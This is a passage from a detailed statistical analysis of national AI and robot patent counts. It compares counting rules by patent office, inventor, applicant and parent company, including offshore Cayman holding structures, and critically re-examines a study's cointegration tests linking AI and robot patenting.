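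The size of China's total also suggests that not all of its AI patent families include a foreign filing. Three quarters of 110,000 families is about 82,500. Chinese applicants made only 123,714 filings abroad in 2024 across all technologies, and one invention can account for several of those. If all 82,500 families included a foreign filing, AI would make up an implausibly large share of China's filings abroad.

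The previous edition, more clearly titled *Worldwide utility patents in AI granted to inventors* (NCSES, 2024), covers 2000–2022 and also counts one granted patent per family, divided according to where the inventors live. The newer count is therefore not a stricter version of the older one. The two use different source databases and different methods of identifying AI patents; the older series combined classification codes with keywords. Differences between their totals therefore cannot be used to work out how many patents are filed only in the inventors' home country.

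Nextgov's *NSF Report shows US-China AI rivalry sharpening* (2024) reports that China and the United States led in AI patents in the earlier edition of the NSF report, followed by South Korea and Japan. The 2026 edition ranks the same four countries in the same order.

### Removing patents filed only at home

WIPO separately counts international families for generative AI, defined as those with documents published by at least two jurisdictions. Their number rose from 1,931 in 2023 to 3,297 in 2025, but their share of all new families fell from about 14% to about 9%.

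WIPO gives two explanations for the low share. Chinese applicants, who produce most of the families, usually file only at home. Many families are also very recent, and their owners may still file abroad or be waiting for a foreign office to publish. The 9% share will therefore probably rise as the 2025 families age, and the fall since 2023 does not prove that inventions have become less valuable.

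WIPO does not divide the 3,297 international families by country. At least 24,100 of the families published in 2025 had inventors in China, so even if all 3,297 had inventors there, only about 14% of China's families would be international.

China's actual share of the international families could be much lower, and estimates based on general patent data differ widely:

- Visual Capitalist reports that 7.3% of Chinese patents are filed internationally. At that rate, China would have about 1,760 of the 3,297 families, or just over half.
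- Chinese applicants had 12.4% of the families with a foreign filing across all technologies in 2020–2021. At that share, China would have only about 410.

China would rank first under the first estimate but could easily fall behind the United States under the second. Neither estimate is specific to AI, so the ranking for international generative AI patent families is uncertain.

Counting patents by inventors' addresses instead of by patent office mainly lowers the American total and leaves China's share almost unchanged. Removing home-only patents has a much larger effect and mainly lowers China's total. Across all technologies, China's share falls from nearly 70% to 12.4%.

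The remaining patents may not be a fair sample of the good ones, because a large exporter can recover the cost of foreign filing more easily than a university or a company that sells only at home. The State Grid Corporation of China, for example, owns 1,144 generative AI patent families and uses the technology to run and maintain its electricity network. It may have little reason to patent even a very useful invention of this kind in Germany or Japan. A filter for foreign filings would favour companies that sell around the world, such as Bosch and Sony.

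The stricter triadic test dates from the 1990s, when, as Roberge notes, the United States, Europe and Japan were the three largest markets. As China and South Korea grew, analysts extended the idea to five offices.

### Foreign laboratories and multinational companies

Counting patents by where inventors live, rather than by owner, favors countries that host many foreign laboratories over countries where large multinationals are based. For example, Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to the US company Alphabet, so an invention by its London researchers counts for the United Kingdom by inventor and for the United States by owner.

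The OECD's figures for 2000–2002 suggest that the choice matters little for the United States and Japan. But the figures cover all technologies, and large AI companies may spread their research across countries differently.

WIPO's lists for generative AI place India, Canada, the United Kingdom, Israel and Switzerland among the top ten inventor locations for 2025, but none of the 25 largest patent owners is based in any of them. All five would probably lose patents to other countries if WIPO credited patent families to the owner's country. Laboratories owned by foreign companies are one likely reason, but many small local companies and universities could produce the same pattern. The lists do not show which explanation matters more.

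All 25 of the largest owners are based in China, the United States, Japan, South Korea or Germany. These countries would not necessarily gain much from a count by owner, because most of the owners' inventions could still come from domestic laboratories. The small share of mixed teams in WIPO's data does not show how much they would gain either, because an inventor count treats an all-Indian team in Bangalore as entirely domestic even if an American company owns the laboratory.

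### AI patents granted by the US office

A count of USPTO patents by inventor's residence combines two of the rules. It shows where inventors live, but only for inventions whose owners wanted protection in the United States. According to the National Science Board, inventors in the United States received 12,000 AI patents from the USPTO in 2024, and inventors in Japan received 2,700.

American inventors lead Japanese inventors by 4.4 to one at the USPTO, but only by 1.3 to one in the NSF's worldwide count of families. Home advantage explains part of the difference. Roberge warns that USPTO data also overstate countries with close economic ties to the United States, such as Canada and Mexico, compared with Europe and Asia. The worldwide count narrows the gap further by merging related American patents into one family.

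Japan ranks second in AI patents granted by the USPTO between 1976 and September 2025. PatentWorld's *Artificial Intelligence*, a web page of patent statistics, counts 145,763 for the United States, 30,150 for Japan and 15,596 for China. It assigns each patent to the location of one main inventor and identifies AI patents by a short list of classification codes. The exact numbers need some caution because the page names no author and gives two different totals for 2023, 29,624 and 26,001. But Japan's total is almost twice China's, so a modest error would not change its rank.

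Japan probably ranked second in 2024 alone, but this is less certain. The National Science Board names Japan immediately after the United States but does not state its rank, and its text gives no figures for China or South Korea. A total going back to 1976 also favours Japan, because its companies were patenting heavily in the United States decades before Chinese companies were.

Chinese inventors have about a ninth as many AI patents as American inventors in PatentWorld's total, but almost eleven times as many in the NSF's worldwide count for 2024. The two figures cover different periods, but much of the difference arises because a large number of Chinese inventions are never submitted to the US patent office.

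## Counts by applicant and by parent company

Inventor counts do not show which company holds a patent or who controls that company. The most detailed data on both come from *Owning the Intelligence*, in which Santarlasci, Rungi, Fattorini and Maslej matched the AI patents granted in 2010–2023 to their applicants and the applicants' owners. China has about 2.7 times as many of these patents as the United States, whether they are counted by applicant or by owner. The Cayman Islands, a Caribbean tax haven, gains the most from the switch to counting by owner, from 1,753 patents to 11,862.

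### From patents to owners

Santarlasci and colleagues looked up each patent behind Stanford's AI Index in Orbis Intellectual Property, a commercial database that links patents to company records. They collected each applicant's country of incorporation, industry and founding year, then used Orbis's ownership records to find its parent company, defined as one with a controlling share of at least 50.01%.

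With this threshold, no applicant can have two parents. If a Japanese group owns 60% of a software company in California and an American fund owns the other 40%, the owner count credits all the company's patents to Japan. If each owned exactly half, the company would have no parent. Listed companies whose shares are spread among many investors, such as IBM, also have no parent, and neither do most universities. Educational institutions alone hold 18% of the patents. When an applicant has no parent, its patents can only be credited to its own country.

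The country totals add up to 414,247 patents under both counts. The owner count therefore sorts the same patents differently without dropping any.

### The two counts side by side

| Place | Applicant count | Owner count | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 220,463 | 207,678 | −12,785 |
| United States | 80,371 | 76,676 | −3,695 |
| South Korea | 38,054 | 38,285 | +231 |
| Japan | 36,436 | 38,976 | +2,540 |
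| European Union | 17,021 | 17,839 | +818 |
| Germany (also in the EU total) | 6,971 | 7,530 | +559 |
| Cayman Islands | 1,753 | 11,862 | +10,109 |
| Hong Kong | 1,044 | 3,215 | +2,171 |
| British Virgin Islands | 37 | 1,746 | +1,709 |

The EU figures are sums over the 27 member states. *Owning the Intelligence* gives a lower applicant total for the EU, 16,689. The difference of 332 equals Denmark's count, so the published total probably omits Denmark by mistake. The EU has less than half as many patents as Japan under either count.

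China and the United States remain first and second. China's share falls from 53.2% to 50.1%, and the United States' share falls from 19.4% to 18.5%.

South Korea ranks third, 1,618 patents ahead of Japan, when patents are counted by applicant, but Japan moves into third, 691 ahead, when they are counted by parent company. The number of applicants credited to Japan also rises, from 2,092 to 2,370, because Japanese groups own many foreign companies that file patents in their own names. South Korea's number barely changes, which suggests that Korean groups file mostly through companies at home. Many of Japan's extra patents may come from subsidiaries in the United States, but the published totals do not show which country each patent came from.

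Counting patents by parent company instead of by applicant produces net gains of about 19,000 patents across all the places that gain, less than 5% of all patents counted. Nearly three quarters of those gains go to the Cayman Islands, Hong Kong and the British Virgin Islands, and the net effect elsewhere is small. The number of patents that change place must be higher than 19,000, because movements in opposite directions cancel out.

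### Why Chinese technology groups have Cayman parents

Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of companies in industries that the government considers strategic, including much of the internet sector. *China in Tax Havens* (Clayton, Coppola and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chinese technology companies raised foreign capital despite these restrictions. The founders set up a holding company in the Cayman Islands and list it on a foreign stock exchange. The holding company then signs contracts with the operating company in China and its Chinese shareholders. These contracts give the holding company control of the operating company and a claim on its profits, but no shares in it.

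Accountants call the operating company a variable interest entity (VIE). International accounting standards let the holding company treat it as part of the group, but the operating company reports to Chinese regulators that Chinese residents own all of it.

The search engine company Baidu is one example. According to Baidu's *Form 20-F* for 2025, the annual report that it files with the US securities regulator, the parent is a Cayman company with its main offices in Beijing. Two of the group's Chinese companies are among the world's 20 largest holders of AI patents, and the parent controls them in different ways:

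- Baidu Online, with 1,940 AI patents, is a wholly owned subsidiary.
- Baidu Netcom, with 4,372, is a VIE. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, owns 99.5% of it and an employee owns the rest.

Li and the employee have signed over their voting rights in Baidu Netcom to people whom the Cayman parent chooses. They must pass on any dividends, and the parent may buy their shares whenever Chinese law allows. Baidu Online lent them 13.4 billion yuan to fund the company's capital. Baidu warns investors that no court in mainland China has tested these agreements.

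A strict 50.01% ownership test would assign Baidu Online's patents to the Cayman Islands but leave Baidu Netcom's in China, because no company owns a majority of Baidu Netcom's shares. The count by owner would then leave more than two thirds of the two companies' patents out of the Cayman parent's total, even though the parent controls them.

The owner count does not assign all the large Chinese internet companies to the Cayman Islands, although it is unclear how Orbis records Baidu Netcom. Among the 352 applicants counted under Cayman parents, the number of patents per applicant has a standard deviation, a measure of spread, of 264. Tencent, which also has a Cayman parent, files through a Shenzhen company with 4,580 AI patents. If that company and Baidu Netcom were both in the Cayman group, the standard deviation would be at least 336, so at least one of them must count for another place,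 most likely China.

### Crediting the offshore parents to China

A simple test of how much these structures matter is to assume that every parent in the Cayman Islands, the British Virgin Islands and Hong Kong is Chinese. The test includes the last two because Chinese groups often have holding companies there too, and Baidu has one in each.

| Parents credited to China | China's total | Share of all patents |
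|---|---|---|
| Mainland China only | 207,678 | 50.1% |
| Plus Cayman Islands | 219,540 | 53.0% |
| Plus British Virgin Islands | 221,286 | 53.4% |
| Plus Hong Kong | 224,501 | 54.2% |

China's total rises by 16,823 patents, or 8%, and its lead over the United States grows from 2.7:1 to 2.9:1. If all these offshore parents were American instead, the United States would still have less than half of China's total, so the first two places do not depend on who controls the offshore companies.

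The applicant count also includes companies registered in these three places. Adding their patents to China's gives 223,297, about 1,200 fewer than the owner count with the same adjustment. This suggests that China's apparent loss of almost 13,000 patents comes largely from where its companies register their parent companies, rather than from foreign groups controlling Chinese applicants.

The figure of 224,501 is an upper limit for this adjustment because some of the parent companies are not Chinese. *Uncovering Offshore Financial Centers* (2017) reports that Taiwanese technology companies often own Chinese firms through Hong Kong and Caribbean islands. Companies from other countries also use the Cayman Islands. *Redrawing the Map of Global Capital Flows* (Coppola, Maggiori and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a finance subsidiary of Petrobras, the Brazilian energy company. Hong Kong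 also has companies of its own, and whether they belong in China's total depends on the purpose of the count.

Two pieces of evidence suggest that the true figure is nearer the upper limit than the lower one. First, Clayton and colleagues estimate that by 2020 Chinese firms accounted for more than 60% of the value of shares issued by foreign-controlled companies in tax havens, not counting Hong Kong. Share values are only a rough guide to patents, since a valuable company may have few of them. Second, among the 20 places with the most AI patents, only the Cayman Islands and Hong Kong patent a mix of technologies closer to China's than to that of the United States.

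### Multinational companies and national labels

Multinational companies make up 23% of the applicants in *Owning the Intelligence* but hold 56% of the patents. The 11,505 multinationals have 230,058 patents, or 20 each on average, while the 39,174 national companies have 184,191, or fewer than five each.

Most multinationals seem to file through companies in their home country; otherwise, the applicant and owner counts would differ by much more. It therefore does not follow that 56% of the patents are credited to the wrong country. But if IBM's headquarters files a patent on an invention from one of its laboratories abroad, both counts credit the United States, so their close agreement is not evidence that the research took place in the country named.

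For more than half of the patents, the national label shows where a company is legally based, but not necessarily where the work was done. The label is a better guide to location for the 44% held by national companies, which have fewer foreign laboratories or none.

The 56% may overstate how much of the research is international. Santarlasci and colleagues do not state how they separate multinationals from national companies. If a parent in another jurisdiction is enough, a Chinese company with a Cayman parent counts as multinational even if all its staff work in Beijing. The study also does not break the 56% down by country, so it does not show whether the American label or the Chinese one is less informative about where research happens.

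### Patents without an applicant or a parent

Orbis has no information on the applicant for about 17% of the AI patents. If the 414,247 patents in the two counts are the other 83%, then about 85,000 patents are not assigned to any country, which is more than the American total.

Even if all the missing patents were American, China would still rank first by applicant, with 220,463 patents against about 165,000 for the United States. China's share of the full collection could be anywhere from 44%, if none of the missing patents were Chinese, to 61%, if all of them were. A share above the published 53% is plausible if the gaps in Orbis, like those in Guidetti and colleagues' data, are largest for China, South Korea and Japan.

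Too many patents are missing from the data to tell whether Japan or South Korea ranks third, so the two countries are best treated as tied. Japan leads by owner and South Korea leads by applicant, but fewer than 1% of the missing patents would be enough to erase Japan's lead, and about 2% would erase South Korea's.

These gaps also make it risky to compare the 53% with shares from an office count. In the AI Index, China had 69.7% of the patents granted in 2023 alone, while the applicant count includes the years before 2017, when the United States was still ahead. A fair test of the counting rule would need office and applicant totals for the same patents over the same 14 years.

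A patent with no applicant is absent from both counts, but a patent with no recorded parent still appears in the owner count. Santarlasci and colleagues probably filled gaps in the parent data with the applicant's country and kept its spelling. This would explain why the owner count lists Hong Kong as both "Hong Kong SAR, China" and "Hong Kong", and Turkey as both "Turkiye" and "Turkey", while the applicant count uses only the first name in each pair.

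If the owner count uses the applicant's country when no parent is on record, 348 of the 3,215 patents it gives to Hong Kong are there only for that reason. The same substitution would not be visible for China or the United States, because their names are the same in both lists. The true differences between the two counts may be larger than those in the table, since some applicants with unrecorded foreign parents would be counted under their own country.

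The published statistics do not include the share of applicants with no parent company on record. The nearest figure is the 14% of applicants with no industry code for the parent, compared with 10% with no code for the applicant. A parent can be on record without an industry code, so the 14% does not measure how often the parent's country is missing.

### When registration moves and research does not

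In a count by applicant, a company can change which country is credited with its patents by registering them to a subsidiary abroad. Microsoft's AI patents, for example, belong mainly to its subsidiary Microsoft Technology Licensing, the sixth-largest applicant in the data with 2,863 patents. Both companies are American, so the patents count as American either way. If Microsoft had placed the subsidiary in Ireland and kept its researchers where they were, all 2,863 patents would have counted as Irish, more than doubling Ireland's total.

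This effect can be strong in small places with low taxes. The Cayman Islands has 37 applicants with 1,753 patents, and the spread of the figures implies that one company holds more than four fifths of these. That company's registration there therefore puts the territory in eleventh place by applicant, ahead of Israel and Sweden. Santarlasci and colleagues warn that tax advantages probably distort the geography of the Cayman data. Barbados has 235 patents by applicant but only 92 by owner, which suggests that foreign groups control most of the patents registered there.

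Parent companies can also move, which changes a count by owner. AsiaOne's *Beijing to bar young 'red-chip' firms from listing outside mainland China* (2026) carries a Reuters report that China's securities regulator has told law firms that companies with offshore parents must move their legal home to China before listing abroad if they were set up after new listing rules took effect in 2023.

The AI start-up StepFun is already moving its legal home back to China. Caixin's *Why China Is Cooling on VIE Structures* (2026) names it and Moonshot AI as start-ups with VIE structures that face difficult choices over where to list. As such companies return, counts by owner could credit more patents to China and fewer to the Cayman Islands, with no change in who does the research. The effect may be modest at first, because the condition does not cover older groups such as Baidu and Tencent, which hold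 far more patents.

Takeovers can also change which country a company's patents count for, depending on which year's ownership records the analyst uses. If a Chinese group bought an independent German company in 2020, a patent granted to that company in 2012 counts for China under current ownership records but for Germany under 2012 records. Santarlasci and colleagues do not state which year's ownership they used.

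A takeover may also change which company files patents for new inventions. *China's Global Ownership* (Bai, Ke and colleagues, 2026) covers Chinese investors' purchases of foreign companies in 2012–2021, across all technologies. The companies they bought spent 6.6% more on research afterwards but did not gain patents, while the Chinese parents' granted patents rose by 204% in the year of their first purchase in a developed economy. A summary from SCCEI, Stanford's research centre on China's economy, presents this as foreign research becoming Chinese patents (*China's Global Corporate Takeovers Turn Foreign R&D into Chinese Patents*).

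The timing gives some reason for doubt, because patents granted in the year of a takeover normally come from applications filed at least two years earlier. Research done after the purchase therefore cannot explain a jump in that year. Companies whose patenting is already growing fast may be more likely to buy abroad. If foreign laboratories do supply some of the parents' later patents, both the applicant count and the owner count will credit that work to China.

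## AI and robot patents: where office and applicant counts disagree

The ownership data begin in 2010 and treat AI as a single field. Guidetti and colleagues go back to 1980, separate AI patents from robot patents, and count them by office and by applicant. Under either rule, Japan is strong in robots early on and China rises sharply later. The long American lead in AI is clearest when patents are counted by applicant.

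They also test whether AI and robot patenting move together over time. In China the two are linked whether they count by office or by applicant. They find other links at the American, European and Japanese offices, but these disappear when they count by applicant. They attribute these differences to how each country organises innovation. The Chinese link holds up under a stricter test than theirs, but the evidence for their explanation is weak.

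The dataset has 257,680 patent families for core AI (AI methods such as learning, reasoning or perception), 7,626 for AI-enhanced robots (robots with built-in AI functions) and 50,733 for traditional robots (all other robots). Each family is dated by its year of application. The year 2019 is excluded because its records were incomplete, which leaves 39 yearly totals for each series, from 1980 to 2018.

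### Sorting the robots

Guidetti and colleagues used a broad list of classification codes to find core AI patents. The list includes codes for drones, database searches and marketing as well as machine learning.

Robot patents were identified by searching titles and abstracts for four phrases. "Robot system" returned 59,268 families, "industrial robot" 25,326, "service robot" 6,179 and "social robot" 117. These add up to 90,890, but the final dataset has 58,359 robot families, which suggests that many families matched more than one phrase.

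A program then split each title and abstract into sentences and searched them for AI terms such as "machine learning", "neural network" or "speech recognition". A robot patent with at least one match was classified as AI-enhanced. A patent for a welding robot that repeats a programmed path would be classified as traditional, but if its abstract mentioned a neural network that corrects the path, it would be classified as AI-enhanced.

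About 13% of the robot families are AI-enhanced under this rule. The exact list of qualifying terms is unclear, but it must be shorter than the list of AI-related words in the study's charts of abstracts. Those charts include "robot", "sensor" and "cloud", and if any one of these were enough, nearly every robot patent would count as AI-enhanced.

The method can both undercount and overcount AI-enhanced robots. A robot that uses AI counts as traditional if only the full text mentions the AI, because the program did not read beyond the abstract. Applicants can also call almost any modern machine "intelligent", which is one of the terms in the study's chart for titles. If Chinese applicants or their translators use such words more freely than others, the method will overstate China's share of AI-enhanced robots. The study gives no error rates by country.

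A yes-or-no label also hides how closely a patent relates to AI or robotics. *Automation and Related Technologies* (Santarelli, Staccioli and Vivarelli, 2021) sorts US patent applications into four levels, from the core of robotics and AI to the periphery. Its data come only from the USPTO, so they can't be used to compare patent offices.

### Shares by office and by applicant

The table summarises how the shares of the world total changed under each rule.

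| Patents | By office | By applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Core AI, early years | No office dominates | Japan has a sizeable share |
| Core AI, late 1990s and 2000s | The US share rises from the early 2000s | The United States has the largest share |
| Core AI, from the mid-2010s | China rises sharply, and the United States and China come to dominate | China rises sharply and narrows the American lead |
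| Traditional robots, 1980s | Japan has by far the largest share | Japan and Europe both have large shares |
| Traditional robots, 2010s | China overtakes every other office | Japan's share has fallen and China's has grown |
| AI-enhanced robots, 2010s | China rises sharply, others change little | China rises sharply, the United States modestly |

Japan's early share of AI patents stands out more when patents are counted by applicant than by office. One likely reason is that the study's office count assigns each patent family to the office where its most cited member was filed, which for some Japanese inventions is probably the US office.

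China was still catching up with the United States in AI patents counted by applicant at the end of the period. China has a large lead in Santarlasci and colleagues' applicant count, but the two results are consistent because that count runs to 2023 and includes the years when China's total grew fastest.

Missing data may also lower China's applicant total in the older series. Guidetti and colleagues filled gaps by hand, but their sample shrank because they relied on confirmed entries. Missing data also prevented them from breaking down the applicant count by technical field. Any remaining gaps probably favour the United States and Europe, because the Asian records were the least complete.

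Europe's total by office is too low for a different reason. The study puts the EPO under "rest of the world", along with WIPO, so the office count for Europe covers mainly the national patent offices. The applicant count assigns a German company's patents to Europe whichever office it used. This could explain why Europe has a large share of early robot patents by applicant but only a middling one by office.

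The two rules agree most closely on robots. Both show Japan's early lead and its later decline. Yearly filings for all robots grew from fewer than 2,000 to nearly 6,000 between 2015 and 2018, and China accounts for much of the increase. AI-enhanced robots were rare everywhere until the early 2010s, so China had no established leader to overtake in that field.

### What it means for two series to be linked

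Yearly patent totals tend to move up or down from the previous year's level, with nothing pulling them back to a fixed average. Two such series can rise together for years by accident, and a regression, which fits a line to the pairs of values, may then show a strong relation where there is none. One remedy is to compare the yearly changes instead of the totals, but this also discards information about the long run, according to the teaching notes *Cointegration and Error Correction Models*.

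A regression on the totals does make sense when the two series are cointegrated, meaning that each one wanders but the gap between them does not. Similarly, a person and a dog on a long leash can both stray anywhere in a park, but they never get far from each other.

In an invented example, two countries have the same number of AI patents, and each is expected to have one tenth as many robot patents.

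| Year | AI patents | Robots, country A | Gap from one tenth | Robots, country B | Gap from one tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 11 | +1 | 11 | +1 |
| 2 | 120 | 11 | −1 | 14 | +2 |
| 3 | 110 | 12 | +1 | 14 | +3 |
| 4 | 150 | 14 | −1 | 19 | +4 |
| 5 | 170 | 18 | +1 | 22 | +5 |
| 6 | 160 | 16 | 0 | 22 | +6 |

Robot patents rise along with AI patents in both countries. In country A the gap between the two series keeps closing, which is consistent with cointegration. In country B the gap grows every year, although the two series have similar shapes.

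In real data nobody knows the right ratio in advance. The economists Robert Engle and Clive Granger therefore proposed a test in two steps. The first is a regression that estimates the relation between the two series:

Y = a + bX + z

Here X could be the number of AI patents and Y the number of robot patents in each year, while z is the gap between the actual number of robot patents and the number the line predicts. The second step checks whether the gap tends to close, by comparing its change in each year with its size in the year before:

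change in z = γ × (last year's z) + random error

If γ (gamma) is −0.5, half of any gap closes in the following year, on average. If γ is zero, the gap has no tendency to close and the series are not cointegrated. The test statistic is the estimate of γ divided by its standard error, so a more negative value is stronger evidence that the series are cointegrated.

### The results

Guidetti and colleagues ran this test on each pair of series, first by office and then by applicant. The percentages in the table are the significance levels they report. If there were no link, about one test in twenty would still give a result significant at 5%. In their text, they report no link for the two American office results that involve core AI, and the table shows these in words instead of percentages.

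| Region | Counted by | AI and AI-enhanced robots | AI and traditional robots | AI-enhanced and traditional robots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Office | −5.069 (1%) | −1.580 | −3.503 (1%) |
| China | Applicant | −4.710 (1%) | −0.806 | −8.199 (1%) |
| United States | Office | no link | no link | −3.368 (5%) |
| United States | Applicant | −0.792 | −1.509 | −0.036 |
| European Union | Office | −2.578 | −4.537 (1%) | −4.340 (1%) |
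| European Union | Applicant | −1.965 | −2.789 | −2.478 |
| Japan | Office | −3.599 (5%) | −2.201 | −2.720 (10%) |
| Japan | Applicant | −1.922 | −1.255 | −2.525 |
| South Korea | Office | −0.648 | −2.004 | −2.855 (10%) |
| South Korea | Applicant | −1.584 | −3.569 (5%) | −2.782 (10%) |

China is the only region where core AI and AI-enhanced robots are linked in both the office and applicant counts. The United States, the EU and Japan each have at least one link in the office count but none in the applicant count. South Korea's link between AI and traditional robots appears only in the applicant count.

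### Which links survive the right thresholds

The first step of the test fits a line by regression, which makes the gaps look steadier than they are. In country B, the gap from one tenth of the AI total grew every year. But the best-fitting line is about 16% of the AI total minus 4.5, and the gaps from that line are −0.4, −0.6, +1.0, −0.4, −0.6 and +1.0, which show no drift. The threshold for a test on fitted gaps therefore has to be more negative than for the ordinary Dickey–Fuller test, which checks whether a single series wanders.

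MacKinnon (2010), in *Critical Values for Cointegration Tests*, used computer simulations to work out how much more negative. For two series, the 5% threshold is −3.33613 − 6.1101/T − 6.823/T², where T is the number of observations in the second step. With 39 yearly totals T is 38, because the first year has no earlier year to compare with, and the threshold is −3.50. The same method gives the others:

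| Significance level | Ordinary Dickey–Fuller test | Engle–Granger test with two series |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.61 | −3.16 |
| 5% | −2.94 | −3.50 |
| 1% | −3.62 | −4.20 |

Guidetti and colleagues describe their procedure as Engle–Granger, but their significance levels mostly fit the ordinary thresholds. For example, they count −2.720 as significant at 10%, although the Engle–Granger threshold is −3.16. In their results by technical field, −2.965 is significant at 10% and −2.981 at 5%, so their 5% threshold must lie between the two, close to −2.94. One pair of results fits neither set of thresholds, because they rate −3.503 as significant at 1% but the stronger −3.599 only at 5%.

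Neither paper sets these results against the Engle–Granger thresholds, but the comparison is simple:

- **Significant at 1%:** China's link between AI and AI-enhanced robots under both rules, China's link between the two kinds of robot by applicant, and both EU links by office.
- **Significant at 5%:** Japan's link between AI and AI-enhanced robots by office, South Korea's link between AI and traditional robots by applicant, and China's link between the two kinds of robot by office.
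- **Significant only at 10%:** the American link between the two kinds of robot by office.
- **Not significant:** the links between the two kinds of robot in Japan by office and in South Korea under both rules.

The last of China's links passes the 5% test by only about 0.001. If the second step included even one extra lag, which would leave 37 observations, the link would fail.

Eight of the 30 tests are significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce one or two, so the results as a whole are unlikely to be noise. The isolated Japanese and South Korean links could still be coincidences, but the main Chinese result is much more reliable.

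Even the stricter thresholds may be too lenient. MacKinnon warns that they can mislead when a series has a steady tendency to rise, as patent totals do. The usual solution is to add a time trend to the first regression, which moves the 5% threshold to about −4.04. Adding the trend also changes the test results, so the test would have to be rerun to show whether China's link still holds.

Every region except the United States also has years with no patents. Guidetti and colleagues adjust for these years with extra variables, but the simulated thresholds do not account for those variables. China had very few AI-enhanced robots before 2010, so its "long-run" link may depend on less than a decade of substantial data.

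### Why a missing link proves little

The contrast between the two counting rules depends on links that are absent when patents are counted by applicant. But a result above the threshold only means that the test did not find a link, and with 38 observations it will miss many real ones. If a fifth of any gap closed each year, a rough calculation puts the typical test result between −2 and −3, so the test would usually miss a real link of this kind.

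At least one of the Chinese test results must be wrong under each counting rule. The tests find that AI patents follow AI-enhanced robots and that AI-enhanced robots follow traditional robots, but they find no link between AI patents and traditional robots. If the first two links are real, the third must be too, so the tests either missed a real link or found a false one. The EU's results by office contain the same contradiction, with AI and AI-enhanced robots both linked to traditional robots but not to each other.

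It is therefore risky to conclude that the EU's links exist at patent offices but not among applicants. The two EU rows also cover different patents, because the office count excludes the EPO. For Japan, gaps in the applicant data could hide a link. The tests do not show whether the office and applicant results differ significantly from each other.

The American results by applicant are more informative. The figure for the two kinds of robot is −0.036, which gives no sign that the gap between them closes. The figure for AI and AI-enhanced robots is −0.792, far from China's −4.710. A short series could hide a slow relation, but it is reasonable to conclude that the link is weaker in the United States than in China.

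### State coordination or a shared boom?

Guidetti and colleagues explain the differences using *The Evolutionary Dynamics of the Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem* (Jacobides, Brusoni and Candelon, 2021), a study of how companies produce and use AI in the United States, China and Europe. The Chinese state coordinates AI development, and in 2017 it chose Baidu to lead in autonomous driving, Alibaba in smart cities and Tencent in medical imaging. Large technology companies are also expected to help established industrial firms adopt AI.

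American technology companies form such partnerships less often. Instead, fast-growing firms with plenty of venture capital tend to displace established ones. Europe has less venture capital and less state direction, so established firms such as Siemens survive and bring in AI through their own networks.

Guidetti and colleagues expect AI and robot patenting to be closely linked where the state brings technology companies and manufacturers together, and loosely linked where firms mainly compete. China and the United States fit this prediction. Guidetti and colleagues place Europe between the two, but when patents are counted by applicant, Europe has no links between AI and robot patenting, the same as the United States.

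The study also says that, by applicant, Japan resembles China and South Korea resembles the United States, but the applicant data do not fit this comparison either. Japan has no links by applicant, like the United States, while South Korea has one. The study's results section even describes Japan's applicant results as mirroring the American ones. The comparison fits the office data better, because there Japan shares China's link between AI and AI-enhanced robots, and South Korea has no link that passes the stricter thresholds.

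A larger problem is that the test cannot detect coordination. It uses national totals, which look the same whether a robot maker and an AI company work together or file separately during the same boom. China's patenting grew quickly in many fields after 2010, which alone could make two Chinese series rise together. The authors acknowledge that their results do not show what causes the links.

One further test would be to check whether Chinese AI patents are also linked to patents in an unrelated field, such as textiles. If they are, the link with robots is probably part of a general boom in patenting. Another would be to count the robot patents that an AI company and a manufacturer filed jointly. This should be possible, at least for patents with complete records, because the dataset includes applicants' names. A high share of joint filings in China would be direct evidence for the explanation.

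Jacobides and colleagues designed their framework to describe relations between technology companies, their partners and governments, not to predict changes in yearly patent totals. They do not cover Japan or South Korea as separate cases, so only the patent results support extending the framework to those countries.

### Links within technical fields

Guidetti and colleagues repeated the tests within six broad fields of the patent classification, including physics, electricity and mechanical engineering. They could do this only by office. Applying the same 5% threshold of −3.50 to these results leaves 18 of the 32 links that they report:

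| Region | Links reported | Links that pass at 5% | Of these, between AI and AI-enhanced robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| United States | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Europe | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Japan | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| South Korea | 5 | 3 | 0 |

Japan has twice as many links here as China, which counts against the claim that China has the most integrated innovation system overall. China leads only for AI and AI-enhanced robots, with links in mechanical engineering and electricity. This supports a narrower claim, that AI-enhanced robots follow core AI more closely in China than elsewhere.

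The field results also contain at least one error. For China, the text reports a link between AI and traditional robots in electricity, but the table gives +3.334, and a positive number means that the gap tends to widen. The printed figure is probably missing a minus sign, but even −3.334 would not meet the 5% threshold.

### Break years and milestones

Guidetti and colleagues also look for structural breaks, years when a series abruptly changes course. They conclude that patents for AI-enhanced robots follow the AI cycle, because both have breaks around 2010, while patents for traditional robots have much earlier ones, such as 1991 in mechanical engineering and 1999 in physics.

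The paper's table assigns these dates differently from the text. It lists the breaks of 1991 and 1999 under core AI, and breaks in 2011 for most fields under traditional robots. Every column seems to be shifted by one place relative to the text. If the table's headings are right, the breaks for AI-enhanced robots came at about the same time as those for traditional robots, which reverses the conclusion.

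The break years for individual countries match the table's headings better. Core AI has breaks in 2000 and 2015 in the United States and in 2015 in China. In both countries, AI-enhanced and traditional robots have the same break years, 2011 and 2015. The break dates therefore give little support to the idea that AI-enhanced robots follow AI rather than older robotics.

Guidetti and colleagues list an event beside each country's break, such as China's "Made in China 2025" plan for 2015. They chose these events after they knew the dates and offer them only as context. With so many inventions, companies and government plans to choose from, an analyst could find a plausible event for almost any year. Some of the choices are weak even as context. For the American break in 2015, the list includes the founding of OpenAI, which happened in December, too late to affect most of that year's patent applications.

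### Robot patents in other counts

An older CSET study, *China's Robotics Patent Landscape* (Abdulla, 2021), counted robot patent families with at least one granted patent, credited them to the country of first filing and left out utility models. By this count, China passed the United States in yearly grants in 2009 and became the world leader in 2015. Guidetti and colleagues also find that China overtook every other office in the 2010s, although they include applications and do not use the office of first filing.

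This is still an office count, but Abdulla gives some reason to trust it as a guide to where applicants are from. CSET researchers had compared the country of first filing with the applicant's country and the first inventor's country, and reported that the three largely agreed. They may agree less often for robot patents if robotics companies do more of their research abroad.

The countries differ much more in foreign filing. Only about 5% of the granted robot families from China in 2005–2019 were also published abroad, compared with about half of those from the United States and Japan. At these rates, China would need about ten times as many granted families as Japan to have the same number published abroad. The size of the home market may explain part of the gap here too because, as Abdulla notes, China has been the largest market for industrial robots since 2013.

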